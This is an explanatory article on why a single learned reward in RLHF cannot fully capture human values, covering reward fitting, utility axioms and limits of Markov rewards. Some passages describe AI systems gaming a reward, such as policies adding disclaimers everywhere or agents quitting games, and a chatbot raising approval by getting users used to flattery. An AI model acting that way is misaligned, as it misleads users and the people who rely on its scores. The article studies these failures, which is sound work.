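# Problem misspecification in reinforcement learning from human feedback: why one reward function does not capture human values

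## How a reward is learned from human comparisons, and what misspecified means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems using people's judgements of their outputs. Usually, people compare pairs of outputs, developers fit a scoring function (the reward model) to those choices, and then they train the system to produce outputs that score well. Developers use RLHF mainly on large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Problem misspecification is a fault in how RLHF defines its task. The method assumes that a single scoring function can represent what people value. If no such function can, some error will remain even if developers collect more data.

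Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. RLHF grew out of the difficulty of writing the rule that assigns this reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot, for which it is hard to think of a good rule. Hand-written rules can also produce unwanted behavior, and the survey's examples include agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. A system can learn from demonstrations instead, but that requires someone who can do the task well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that people often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

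Two research groups independently introduced learning from such preferences in 2011, and *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) popularized the version that language-model developers later adopted. For mathematics and programming, developers can now often replace the human judge with an automatic checker. These checkers do not measure tone, safety or general helpfulness, so Liu and colleagues treat them as a complement to RLHF.

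### One prompt, two answers

Before collecting human comparisons, developers usually fine-tune the language model on answers that people wrote, so that it follows instructions. The three steps of RLHF start from this fine-tuned model.

Learning a reward starts with a person comparing responses. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries judged the responses of 21 language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. The training data contain the prompt, both answers and which one was preferred, but not the reason. Perhaps the person wanted the right name, liked the caution, or trusted the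 longer answer.

Researchers also choose how to record people's judgements. In the experiments of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, people watched pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say they were impossible to compare. The researchers recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded the incomparable pairs, so the reward model was never trained on the cases in which a person found no common scale.

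In the second step, developers fit the reward model. They commonly take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. Write that number as $r(x, y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. To connect it with what people chose, they need an assumption about how choices come about, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that the winner $y_w$ beats the loser $y_l$ as

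$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The difference between two answers' rewards predicts how often one will be preferred to the other, just as a difference in Elo points predicts a chess player's chance of winning. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. With a gap of 1.10, the higher-reward answer wins 75% of comparisons, and with a gap of 2.20 it wins 90%. Adding 5 to every answer's reward changes no prediction, because only the gaps matter. The zero point is therefore a convention, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) sets it by shifting the scores so that the reference summaries in its dataset average zero.

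Fitting means choosing the reward function that makes the observed choices as probable as possible. In practice developers minimize the loss

$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

If the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 1.10 higher than the Zuma answer, this comparison adds $-\log 0.75$, about 0.29, to the sum. If it scores the Zuma answer higher by the same amount, the comparison adds about 1.39. Training adjusts the network to lower the average over many thousands of pairs.

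The third step trains the language model itself. In this setting researchers call it the policy, written $\pi$, and think of it as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. It generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimization algorithm (for a long time usually one named PPO, proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective has two parts:

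$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the fine-tuned model from before the comparisons, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from that model's. It is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ more. The KL weight $\beta$ sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence.

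Developers accept that tradeoff because they do not trust the reward model on every output. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, one stated purpose of the penalty is to stop the policy from producing text too different from what the reward model was trained on. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers similarly said they wanted to limit overoptimization, which is training against the reward past the point where true quality stops rising.

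The strength of the penalty depends on $\beta$. In the exact solution to the objective, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If two answers were equally likely at the start and differ in reward by 1.10, then with $\beta = 1$ the better one ends up three times as likely, which matches the 75% of people who preferred it. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used $\beta = 0.05$, and 0.0325 with its larger reward models. At 0.05 the same gap multiplies the odds by $e^{22}$, more than three billion, so the policy would practically never give the answer that a quarter of people preferred. PPO only approximates the exact solution, and reward models differ a lot in the range of their scores, so a value of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the rewards. Even so, a modest majority among raters can become near-certainty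 in the trained model.

Some newer methods skip the separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), rearranges the exact solution above so that the policy's probabilities serve as the reward, then fits them directly to the comparisons. Liu and colleagues note that DPO keeps both of the older method's assumptions, the single hidden score and the Bradley-Terry link from scores to choices. Any flaw in those assumptions therefore affects DPO as well.

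### A line through a curve

In statistics, a model is misspecified when the truth lies outside the possibilities the model allows. The textbook case is a straight line fitted to a curve. Suppose $y$ is exactly $x^2$ and an analyst, who doesn't know this, collects values of $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best straight line through those points is $y = x - 1/6$. Adding a million more points doesn't change this line, which is wrong at almost every $x$.

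Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Lean Regression*, split the distance between a data point and the best line into two parts. One is noise, the scatter of observations around the true curve. The other, which they call the nonlinearity, is the distance between the curve and the line. More data averages out the effect of noise on the fitted line but doesn't reduce the nonlinearity, which comes from using a line to describe a curve.

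Under misspecification, the best fit depends on where the data fall, which matters a good deal for RLHF. If the analyst had drawn $x$ from between 1 and 2, the best line would have had a slope of 3 instead of 1. If the analyst had used the first line at $x = 2$, the prediction would have been about 1.8, but the true value is 4. With a correctly specified model, the location of the data would not change the target of the fit.

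The same thing happens with models other than straight lines. RLHF fits a reward by choosing the function that makes the data most probable, a method statisticians call maximum likelihood. The Stanford lecture *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) shows that when no member of the assumed family is true, the estimate converges, as the data grow without limit, to the member closest to the truth in KL divergence. Policy training uses KL divergence to keep the model near its starting point, whereas here it measures how far the fitted distribution is from the true one. Halbert White set out the rigorous conditions for this result in "Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models" (Econometrica, 1982).

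The closest approximation a model can give may still be poor. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) includes an example in which the best linear approximation to a curve is a bad one. But many misspecified models are useful, as George Box noted in his maxim that all models are wrong but some are useful. Calling reward learning misspecified therefore tells us only that some error will remain, not how large it is or whether it occurs where it matters.

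A small invented example shows this leftover error in reward learning. Suppose people pick answer A over B 75% of the time, and B over C 75% of the time. To match these rates, the Bradley-Terry model needs a reward gap of 1.10 between A and B and another 1.10 between B and C. The gap between A and C is then 2.20, which means A must beat C 90% of the time. But suppose people also pick A over C only 75% of the time, because they have a clear ranking in mind and make a mistake on one comparison in four, however far apart the answers are. With unlimited comparisons, spread equally over the three pairs, the fit settles on win rates of about 68%, 68% and 82%, instead of the true 75% for each. If nobody compares A with C, the fit matches the two observed pairs exactly but predicts 90% for the third, and nothing in the data reveals the error.

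The reward model still ranks the three answers correctly in this example, so the harm is mild. The assumption about how people choose was false, but people did have a single scale of better and worse. In other cases they have no such scale, and there may be no correct ranking for the reward model to recover.

Modern reward models are large neural networks that can fit almost any curve, so they are more flexible than the straight lines in the analogy. They are still restricted by their inputs and output. The network receives only a prompt and an answer, and it returns only one number. It cannot give the Ramaphosa answer a high score for a reader who likes caveats and a low score for one who wanted just the name, unless their prompts differ. A bigger network with the same inputs and output has the same limitation.

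### The claim that reward learning is misspecified twice

The name "problem misspecification" comes from Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in their survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They sort the difficulties of RLHF by whether they arise in collecting feedback, fitting the reward model, or training the policy. In the section on reward modelling, they call the standard approach to representing human values "a doubly-misspecified problem".

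The first misspecification is in modeling one person's preferences. What somebody prefers depends on circumstances that the training examples leave out, and it changes over time. More fundamentally, a reward function may be the wrong kind of object for describing human preferences. The second misspecification is in modeling many people's preferences together. Raters differ in what they want, what they know and how well they judge. The survey collects agreement rates, among raters or between raters and researchers, of 63% to 77% from three well-known RLHF projects. Standard practice treats the disagreement as noise around a single true score. Casper and colleagues argue that where preferences really do differ, the majority wins and under-represented groups may lose out.

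In their notation, the standard setup has one human $\mathcal{H}$, whose desires fit some reward function $r_{\mathcal{H}}$, and each piece of feedback depends on that human, the example and random noise. In an appendix, they offer a replacement that draws the human from a population, adds a variable for the context in which the person gives feedback, and separates the example from what the person can see of it. For a robot hand filmed by one camera, the example and what the person can see of it differ a lot. The ordinary reward model has no input for the person or the context. Later work calls such missing influences on a rater's judgement hidden context.

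Casper and colleagues label both misspecifications "fundamental" rather than "tractable". A tractable problem is one that better methodology could reasonably address within RLHF, for instance by training evaluators more carefully. A fundamental problem is one that nobody could overcome without a method that no longer counts as RLHF. Better practice may still reduce it, but developers should either avoid it by using another method or compensate for it with other safety measures. The label doesn't directly measure how much damage a problem does.

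The paper describes its line between tractable and fundamental problems as soft. It counts raters' careless mistakes as tractable even though nobody can eliminate them. Its appendix rates the one-person problem as "marginal" because better modelling can help in practice, but only within limits set by context that no one can model perfectly and by doubts about reward functions as such. It describes the many-person problem as a broader limitation of AI alignment itself, "instead of being a fundamental limitation with RLHF". This fits poorly with the paper's own criterion, since leaving RLHF would not remove a problem that every method of alignment shares.

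The survey defines RLHF broadly, as any combination of feedback collection, reward modelling and policy optimization. A system that fits separate rewards for separate groups would still qualify, and the survey lists modelling several evaluators as one way to improve on majority rule. The claim is therefore stronger against a single reward function, which most systems used when the survey was written, than against RLHF as the survey defines it. Where one policy serves all the groups, someone would still have to decide how to combine their rewards.

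The survey distinguishes misspecification from two related failures, and the South African example can illustrate all three. The problem is misspecified if readers disagree about whether the caveat improves the answer, but the reward model must still give that answer a single score. In misgeneralization, a suitable reward function exists and the labels are correct, but the fitted model rewards the wrong feature. For example, if the winning answers in the data were usually hedged, the model might reward hedging instead of accuracy. Reward hacking comes afterwards, when the policy learns to add disclaimers to everything because disclaimers score well. Casper and colleagues treat the first two as sources of error in the reward, and hacking as the result of optimizing hard against a reward that contains errors, whatever their source.

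Liu and colleagues use "misspecification" more broadly, for nearly any gap between the learned reward and the true one, and describe reward hacking itself as decision-making under model misspecification. The narrower usage is more helpful for deciding what to do, because collecting more comparisons helps with a gap caused by having too few (usually called overfitting) but not with one caused by the form of the reward function. Misgeneralization is harder to classify because it can also persist with unlimited data, when many reward functions agree on every comparison people ever make but differ on answers they never saw. In that case one of those functions is right, whereas under misspecification no function of the assumed form would match people's choices on every possible pair, even if one happens to fit the pairs they judged.

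Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, suggest treating a reward model as a target for optimization rather than an accurate picture of human values. A misspecified reward is then acceptable as long as training on it gives good results. But they also trace the assumptions that this use still relies on: that human preferences exist, that all of them can be quantified, and that a higher score corresponds to better behaviour. Economists and philosophers have long disputed the second assumption, which is in doubt even for a single person's preferences.

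## Whether one person's values can be written as a single score

Reinforcement learning usually represents a goal by a number. The idea behind this is the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004: everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing one numerical signal, added up over time and averaged over chance. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the hypothesis began as a way of organizing research and led to many of the field's best-known algorithms. If the hypothesis is true of a person's values, some reward function represents them exactly, and developers only have to find it.

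*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out which conditions a person's preferences must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold, and calls the hypothesis itself neither true nor false. Four of the conditions come from the utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. The paper adds a fifth, about time.

### Four conditions, and people who break them

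The conditions apply to gambles as well as to guaranteed outcomes. Here $A \succsim B$ means that a person likes $A$ at least as much as $B$, and $pA + (1-p)C$ is a gamble that gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise.

Completeness requires that, for every pair of options, a person finds A at least as good as B ($A \succsim B$), B at least as good as A ($B \succsim A$), or both. If both hold, the person is indifferent, as when someone would be equally happy with an apple or a banana. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. This person may find neither option better without finding them equal. If the options were equal, a slightly higher salary abroad would make moving the better one, and for many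 people it wouldn't.

One reply is that the person is undecided and would form a preference after more thought. The salary test can't rule this out, because someone who is unsure which life is better would also ignore a small raise. Another reply is that such gaps are irrational because they expose people to losses. Suppose a woman owns $A$ and cannot rank $B$ against either $A$ or a slightly worse version, $A^-$. She might swap $A$ for $B$, then $B$ for $A^-$, and end up with something she likes less than $A$. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends an argument of this type. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report, Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen answer that she can avoid the loss by refusing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She then keeps $B$ and still has no ranking of $A$ and $B$.

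Transitivity requires that someone who likes $A$ at least as much as $B$, and $B$ at least as much as $C$, also likes $A$ at least as much as $C$. A reader who prefers whichever of two answers wins on more of three criteria can violate this. Suppose answer $A$ is the most accurate and second in clarity, $B$ is the shortest and second in accuracy, and $C$ is the clearest and second in brevity. Then $A$ beats $B$ on accuracy and clarity, $B$ beats $C$ on accuracy and brevity, and $C$ beats $A$ on clarity and brevity. No three scores can reproduce this cycle. In this case, one can reply fairly convincingly that the reader has made a mistake, because counting criteria ignores how large the differences are and doesn't determine which of the three answers to pick.

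Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option doesn't reverse a preference between them. If a person prefers an apple to a banana, they should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a limit attached can violate this condition. Suppose a patient wants the most effective drug whose risk of a serious side effect is at most 1%. Drug $A$ has a risk of 1%, and drug $B$ works better but has a risk of 2%, so she picks $A$. She then joins a trial where a coin flip decides whether she gets the drug she chooses or a harmless sugar pill. Her total risk is now 0.5% if she chooses $A$ and 1% if she chooses $B$. Both are within her limit, so she prefers the coin flip with $B$.

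One could reply that she is confused, because if the coin lands on the drug she will take exactly the risk she refused before. That reply is reasonable for a single patient, but less convincing against a hospital or a company that caps the total harm it causes across many cases, which is an ordinary way to write a safety rule.

Continuity requires that if $A \succsim B \succsim C$, there is some probability $p$ at which the person is indifferent between $B$ and the gamble $pA + (1-p)C$. Let $A$ be dinner at a good restaurant, $B$ dinner at home, and $C$ the death of one's child. Many parents would say that no risk of $C$, however small, is worth a better meal. But the same parents drive their families to restaurants and accept a tiny risk of a fatal crash, so they are probably wrong about their own preferences. Continuity sets no minimum size for the acceptable risk, so one in a billion would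 satisfy it. This argument is weaker against someone who refuses ever to help plan a murder and regards that refusal as a limit on conduct, not as a very strong preference.

When preferences meet all four conditions, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem guarantees a utility function $u$ such that the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher average $u$. Only its zero point and unit are arbitrary. Psychologists have documented many ways people's choices depart from this theory. Bowling and colleagues answer that people's goals are distinct from how they behave in pursuing them. This supports the hypothesis as a claim about goals, but it helps RLHF less, because RLHF uses people's behavior as its data.

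### Rewards that add up over time

A utility function over whole histories is not yet a reward function. Standard reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action and not on what came before. For preferences to fit one, Bowling and colleagues show, the value of a history $h$ with an extra step $t$ placed in front must be

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

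where $\gamma(t)$, between 0 and 1, is a discount on everything that follows. Their fifth condition states this in terms of preferences. It requires that adding the same first step to two histories shrinks the difference in value between them by the factor $\gamma(t)$, or leaves it unchanged.

Promises violate this condition. Suppose a person doesn't care whether a friend spends Saturday gardening or reading. If the friend first promises to help in the garden, the person cares a good deal which one the friend does. The difference in value between the two Saturdays was zero, and multiplying zero by a discount can't make it positive. A designer can fix this by including the promise in the description of Saturday's situation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list promise-keeping among the preferences that Markov rewards express badly without this kind of careful design.

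*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that some tasks have no Markov reward. In the paper, a policy picks an action in each state, and a task can be a set of acceptable policies that the reward must make better than all others. The clearest example has two states and two actions, and the task is to choose a different action in each state.

To see why this fails, call the states morning and evening and the actions walking and swimming. The day moves from morning to evening and back whatever the person does, and the goal is to do one of each daily. Let $r_m$ and $r_e$ be the rewards for an action in the morning and in the evening, and let $c_m$ and $c_e$ be the positive weights that discounting puts on mornings and evenings. Walking in the morning and swimming in the evening has the value

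$$V(\text{walk, swim}) = c_m r_m(\text{walk}) + c_e r_e(\text{swim}),$$

and the other three policies have values of the same form. Adding them in pairs gives

$$V(\text{walk, swim}) + V(\text{swim, walk}) = V(\text{walk, walk}) + V(\text{swim, swim}),$$

because each side contains the same four terms. If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would have to be larger than the right. So no choice of rewards works. Rewarding a morning walk and an evening swim singles out one acceptable policy, but making the reverse order equally good makes all four policies equal.

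The reward fails because it gives the evening swim the same value whatever happened in the morning. If the evening state recorded the morning's activity, the reward could favor the other activity. Bowling and colleagues explain the failure the same way, saying that the task violates their fifth condition and that a richer description of the state fixes the problem.

Such tasks are not rare, at least in small artificial environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, usually with four states and three actions, and checked each set for a reward that could single it out. In nearly every setting some sets had no suitable reward, and the share of sets with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Several rewards used together can do more. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that every set of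 deterministic policies has a multidimensional reward that characterizes it.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, required a reward to rank imperfect policies correctly as well as identify the best ones. The ranking matters because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy. A test based on the best policy alone is also easy to pass, since any single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward. They found that Markov rewards fail the stricter test on most tasks of three kinds.

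When a task has several objectives, a single reward function can match a person's ranking of policies only if that ranking follows a weighted sum of the objectives. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on helpfulness and caution. Someone who judges a policy by its lower score prefers the balanced one. With weight $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on caution, the lopsided policies get $10w$ and $10(1-w)$. One of them always gets at least 5 and the balanced policy gets 4, so no choice of weights ranks the balanced policy first. Alternating at random between the lopsided policies would average 5 on each objective, but every action would fail completely on one of them. Skalse and Abate prove similar failures for rankings that put one objective strictly first and rankings that set a minimum on one objective before maximizing another.

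Caution about risk causes a different problem. A person may prefer a guaranteed total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists describe this with a utility that rises more and more slowly as the total grows. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reshape the total in this way across all possible histories if each step of delay leaves a reward with at least half its weight. The only changes that keep the same order of histories are changes of unit and zero point, and neither makes a system more cautious. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how much one has already gained, and a Markov reward does not take past gains into account.

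The third kind of task concerns what a system could do, as in the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". For a known environment, a designer can write a reward that penalizes every state from which the system can't return. But those states differ between environments, and no single reward expresses the instruction in all environments. Skalse and Abate conclude that reward-learning methods, which nearly always assume a single Markov reward, will often be misspecified.

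### The dispute over "Reward is Enough"

In "Reward is Enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximize reward. They held that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. They regarded methods that use several objectives as solutions to special cases.

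Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accepted that one reward could produce some abilities, such as knowledge and imitation, but argued that it accounts poorly for social intelligence and for the full complexity of human language, in which a speaker may want both to persuade a listener and to keep the listener's trust. They also argued that the single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one entry. Methods for lists therefore also work for a single reward, but the reverse is not true. Keeping objectives separate also lets a system adapt quickly when their importance changes, because it has a record of each objective, which a system given only the total lacks.

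The two papers partly answer different questions. A single reward might be enough to produce an intelligent system without accurately representing anyone's values, and only the question of accuracy bears on misspecification. Whether a single reward can express attitudes to risk depends on what it may take into account. Bowling and colleagues point out that if preferences meet the four classical conditions, a designer can set each step's reward to the change in the utility of the whole history so far. This reward is a single number and can express caution about risk, but it requires a complete memory of the past, so Skalse and Abate's result about Markov rewards still stands. Remembering the past does not help with strict limits or incomparable options, because these violate the four conditions.

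### How much of this applies to a chatbot

In the usual form of RLHF, the reward model scores a finished answer to a prompt. The whole answer counts as one action, so there are no rewards to add up over time. If answers have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them. When a person can rank all of these answers completely and without cycles, with ties allowed, a score that matches the ranking always exists. One such score is the number of other answers each answer beats. If $y$ beats $y'$, it also beats everything that $y'$ beats, plus $y'$ itself, so its score is higher.

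The count reproduces the ranking under any rule, even if the person judges answers by their weaker side or puts honesty strictly before everything else. Vamplew and colleagues correctly note that no single score can represent some strict orders of priority, but that problem arises with continuously varying quantities, not with a finite list. Most of the impossibility results therefore do not apply to a single answer to a single prompt. In that case, a misspecified reward must have some other cause: values that the person cannot compare, context that the reward model lacks, values that change, or values that concern more than one answer.

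A clarifying question is useful because it makes a better answer possible two turns later, and a reward model that scores the question alone may miss this. The promise and the two daily activities also have simple counterparts in conversations, such as a user who wants exactly one of two replies to include a joke. Developers can score the entire conversation instead, but the number of possible histories grows quickly with length, which is one reason Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on full histories are a reasonable thing to learn.

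People can also care about the policy as a whole, but apart from the KL penalty, training maximizes only the average score. A couple who keep asking for baby names, for example, might want the suggestions split evenly between two favorites. The average of two scores can't exceed the larger one, so no reward makes an even split better than always giving the higher-scoring name. If the scores are equal, every split is equally good, including always giving the same name. The KL penalty then keeps the starting model's proportions, which may not be even.

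A policy assigns probabilities to possible answers, so the independence and continuity axioms matter again. A company might want its chatbot to be as helpful as possible while giving dangerous instructions in at most one answer in a million. No fixed penalty for a dangerous answer is quite equivalent to this limit, because a large enough gain in helpfulness would justify exceeding it. A very large penalty may come close in practice.

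Missing context probably affects ordinary chatbot use more often, since the reward model has no input for who is asking or why. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that raters usually judge an answer for a particular purpose, such as how well it follows an instruction, rather than whether it is good for the user overall. Scores learned from these ratings are reasonable guides for that purpose but are unlikely to carry over to others.

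Giving the reward model the missing context as an extra input solves part of the problem. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if the system plans across contexts, it would have an incentive to steer users toward requests that are easier to satisfy. This concern applies more to an assistant that works with the same person for months than to a chatbot that answers one question at a time.

### Values without a common scale

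Even with full context, a person may have no complete ranking. The argument that values are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure, is an argument against completeness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' version has four premises:

1. People judge options by several distinct values, such as honesty, helpfulness and safety.
2. People do not start with an overall preference. They construct it by weighing these separate judgements.
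3. In some choices a person has no way to weigh them, so that neither option is better and the two are not equally good.
4. A score orders every pair, because one number is higher or the two are equal.

So no score matches the person's values in those choices. Giving the two options equal scores does not help. Suppose someone can't compare $A$ with $B$, or $B$ with a slightly improved version of $A$. If $A$ and $B$ have equal scores, the improved $A$ scores higher than $B$, but the person does not rank it higher.

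Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes a stronger claim, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. In Spizzirri's reading, liberty, equality and mercy have no right weights for people to discover. One of his examples is a content moderation system that must balance free expression, user safety, cultural sensitivity and factual accuracy. Any fixed weighting, he argues, will sacrifice something that matters in some cases.

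The dispute is over the third premise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in real people, so the premise has some support beyond philosophical examples. But the lack of a common measure does not by itself show that options cannot be ranked. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* lists incommensurability and incomparability as separate things that a reward function excludes. A doctor may have no common measure for honesty and kindness and still be sure that a serious lie is worse than a slightly blunt sentence. Spizzirri infers from the lack of a common measure that there is no complete ranking, and this step needs further argument. It is most plausible when each option is much better in one respect and much worse in another.

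People can choose an option without judging it better. A defender of single scores can reply that the choice gets made anyway, since the migrant either goes or stays and a chatbot has to give some answer. Spizzirri himself makes a similar criticism of systems that keep several objectives separate. They must still select one policy when they act, so they have only postponed the weighing. The criticism is fair, and it weakens the case against scores in particular, because every system that acts faces the same difficulty. Still, a single score does not show when a person has judged neither option better, and a system that represents this gap can lay out both options or ask the user.

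Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that picking either option when neither is better could be harmful, because a system with a complete ranking might reliably push people toward particular careers or forms of society before they had formed a preference of their own. Policy training makes this worry realistic because it can turn a small reward gap into a strong preference. A gap of 0.1 predicts that one answer wins 52.5% of comparisons, but at a KL weight of 0.05 it multiplies the odds of that answer over the other by $e^2$, or about 7.4. When raters mark a pair as incomparable and researchers discard it, as in the 2017 experiments, a gap of this size could come entirely from how the network generalizes from other pairs.

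Another proposal is to rank ways of resolving conflicts instead of the values themselves. Spizzirri answers that these higher-level preferences are values too, so they can also conflict, and the process either continues forever or ends in an arbitrary choice. The claim that the final choice must be arbitrary seems poorly supported. People often accept a procedure, such as a vote or a professional code, while disagreeing about the values behind it, and a procedure that someone endorses on reflection is not arbitrary in any obvious sense. But the result of such a procedure, even if fair, is not a measurement of what the person values.

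Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people are usually willing to trade their values off against each other in narrow settings without sharp moral or practical dilemmas, so they do not reject single scores there. Their examples include buying groceries, planning travel, solving math homework, and balancing correctness against verbosity. Much of what people ask chatbots is of this kind. Although incommensurability is a serious objection to a single score for all of a person's values, it is therefore a weak objection to scoring how well an answer explains long division.

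### Values that do not stay fixed

A score that fits someone today may not fit them later. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe how preferences change when people learn facts, adapt to what is available to them, reconsider what they want, or deliberately cultivate a new taste. If the change comes only from learning, a system could aim at what the person would want if better informed. That aim does not settle cases in which a person adopts a new way of life, because the earlier and later preferences may be equally well informed. Someone would then have to decide how much weight to give each stage of the person's life.

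Spizzirri argues that any fixed statement of values goes out of date, even if it was accurate when written, because the meaning of its concepts depends on the circumstances of the time. A widely used AI system changes those circumstances, and a concept can then split in ways its writers did not foresee. Suppose developers train a system to value transparency, by which they mean giving clear explanations of its reasoning. Later the system becomes able to give clear and convincing explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answer. The original training does not show whether the developers meant clarity or faithfulness to the actual reasoning. More data of the old kind would not show this either, because the raters were not distinguishing between the two.

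Spizzirri accepts that collecting new judgements and retraining is the right direction, but says it replaces an old snapshot with a newer one that stays fixed until the next update. He wants systems whose values, and the concepts behind them, keep developing through interaction, and he leaves open whether anyone can build them. He does not estimate how quickly a snapshot becomes outdated, which matters a great deal in practice. Judgements about whether a summary is accurate may remain usable for years, while judgements about acceptable emotional closeness between people and chatbots could become outdated much sooner. Spizzirri grants that fixed specifications are often adequate for bounded, closely monitored tools, and that frequent updates can keep the gap between the snapshot and current values tolerable. His case is strongest for autonomous systems that change their surroundings faster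 than developers revise the training.

Retraining has another problem when the system itself influences the new judgements. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences through interaction, so a snapshot may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. A chatbot could raise its approval scores by giving people what they already want or by changing what they want. If it gradually accustoms users to flattery, they will favor flattering answers in later comparisons, and a reward model fitted to those comparisons will predict them correctly. The score would then match users' current preferences but would not show whether they would have endorsed the change beforehand.

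## What a rater's choice does and does not reveal

Suppose a person has a complete and stable ranking of answers, with a true score for each one. Developers see only the person's choices. If the developers are wrong about how scores lead to choices, training can produce the wrong reward even though a single score fits this person's values perfectly.

Most work assumes that people are noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, which means that they choose better options more often but not always. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use this rule for the probability that a person picks option $y$ from a set $C$. For options with known rewards it is

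$$P(y \mid C) = \frac{e^{k\,r(y)}}{\sum_{y' \in C} e^{k\,r(y')}}.$$

The number $k$ is the choice sharpness, or how reliably the person picks the option of higher value. At $k = 0$ the person picks at random, and when $k$ is large the person almost always picks the best option. With two options and $k = 1$, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

The formula assumes that how often a person errs depends only on the gap in value, so the better of two answers always wins more than half of its comparisons. It therefore can't describe a rater who keeps preferring worse answers because of their tone. Yet people do make systematic errors. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) mentions undue optimism and the overvaluing of immediate rewards among the known ones. The formula also assumes that the person considered every option in $C$,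 and that the same gap is equally easy to see in a poem and in a tax calculation.

Suppose a rater makes a systematic error. A correct but hedged answer is worth 1 to the rater and a wrong but confident one is worth 0, but at a glance, confidence adds 2 to the wrong answer's apparent value. If the rater otherwise follows the formula with $k = 1$, the wrong answer wins $\sigma(2-1)$, or 73%, of the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model matches this rate exactly by scoring the wrong answer 1 higher. In the earlier example with three answers, comparing all the pairs would reveal a poor fit, but here the fit is perfect. The reward is still wrong because the reward model has learned value plus bias, and nobody can separate the two from the choices alone.

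### A better option that loses most comparisons

Casper and colleagues give an example in which an evaluator's choices favor the worse option. Option A is worth 1, and the evaluator always recognizes this. Option B is worth 10, but the evaluator notices its value only 40% of the time and otherwise judges it to be worth 0. B might be a computer program with a safeguard that readers often overlook. If the evaluator always picks whichever option looks better, A wins 60% of the comparisons. But the evaluator's judgements of B average $0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 0 = 4$, four times the value of A, so averaging even these flawed judgements would favor B.

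If a rater chooses A over B 60% of the time, A gets a reward advantage of 0.41. At a KL weight of 0.05, that is enough to make a policy that started with even odds almost never choose B. Casper and colleagues explain that comparisons lead to policies with a high median value rather than a high average. This problem arises even when all the choices come from one person, before anyone pools raters who disagree.

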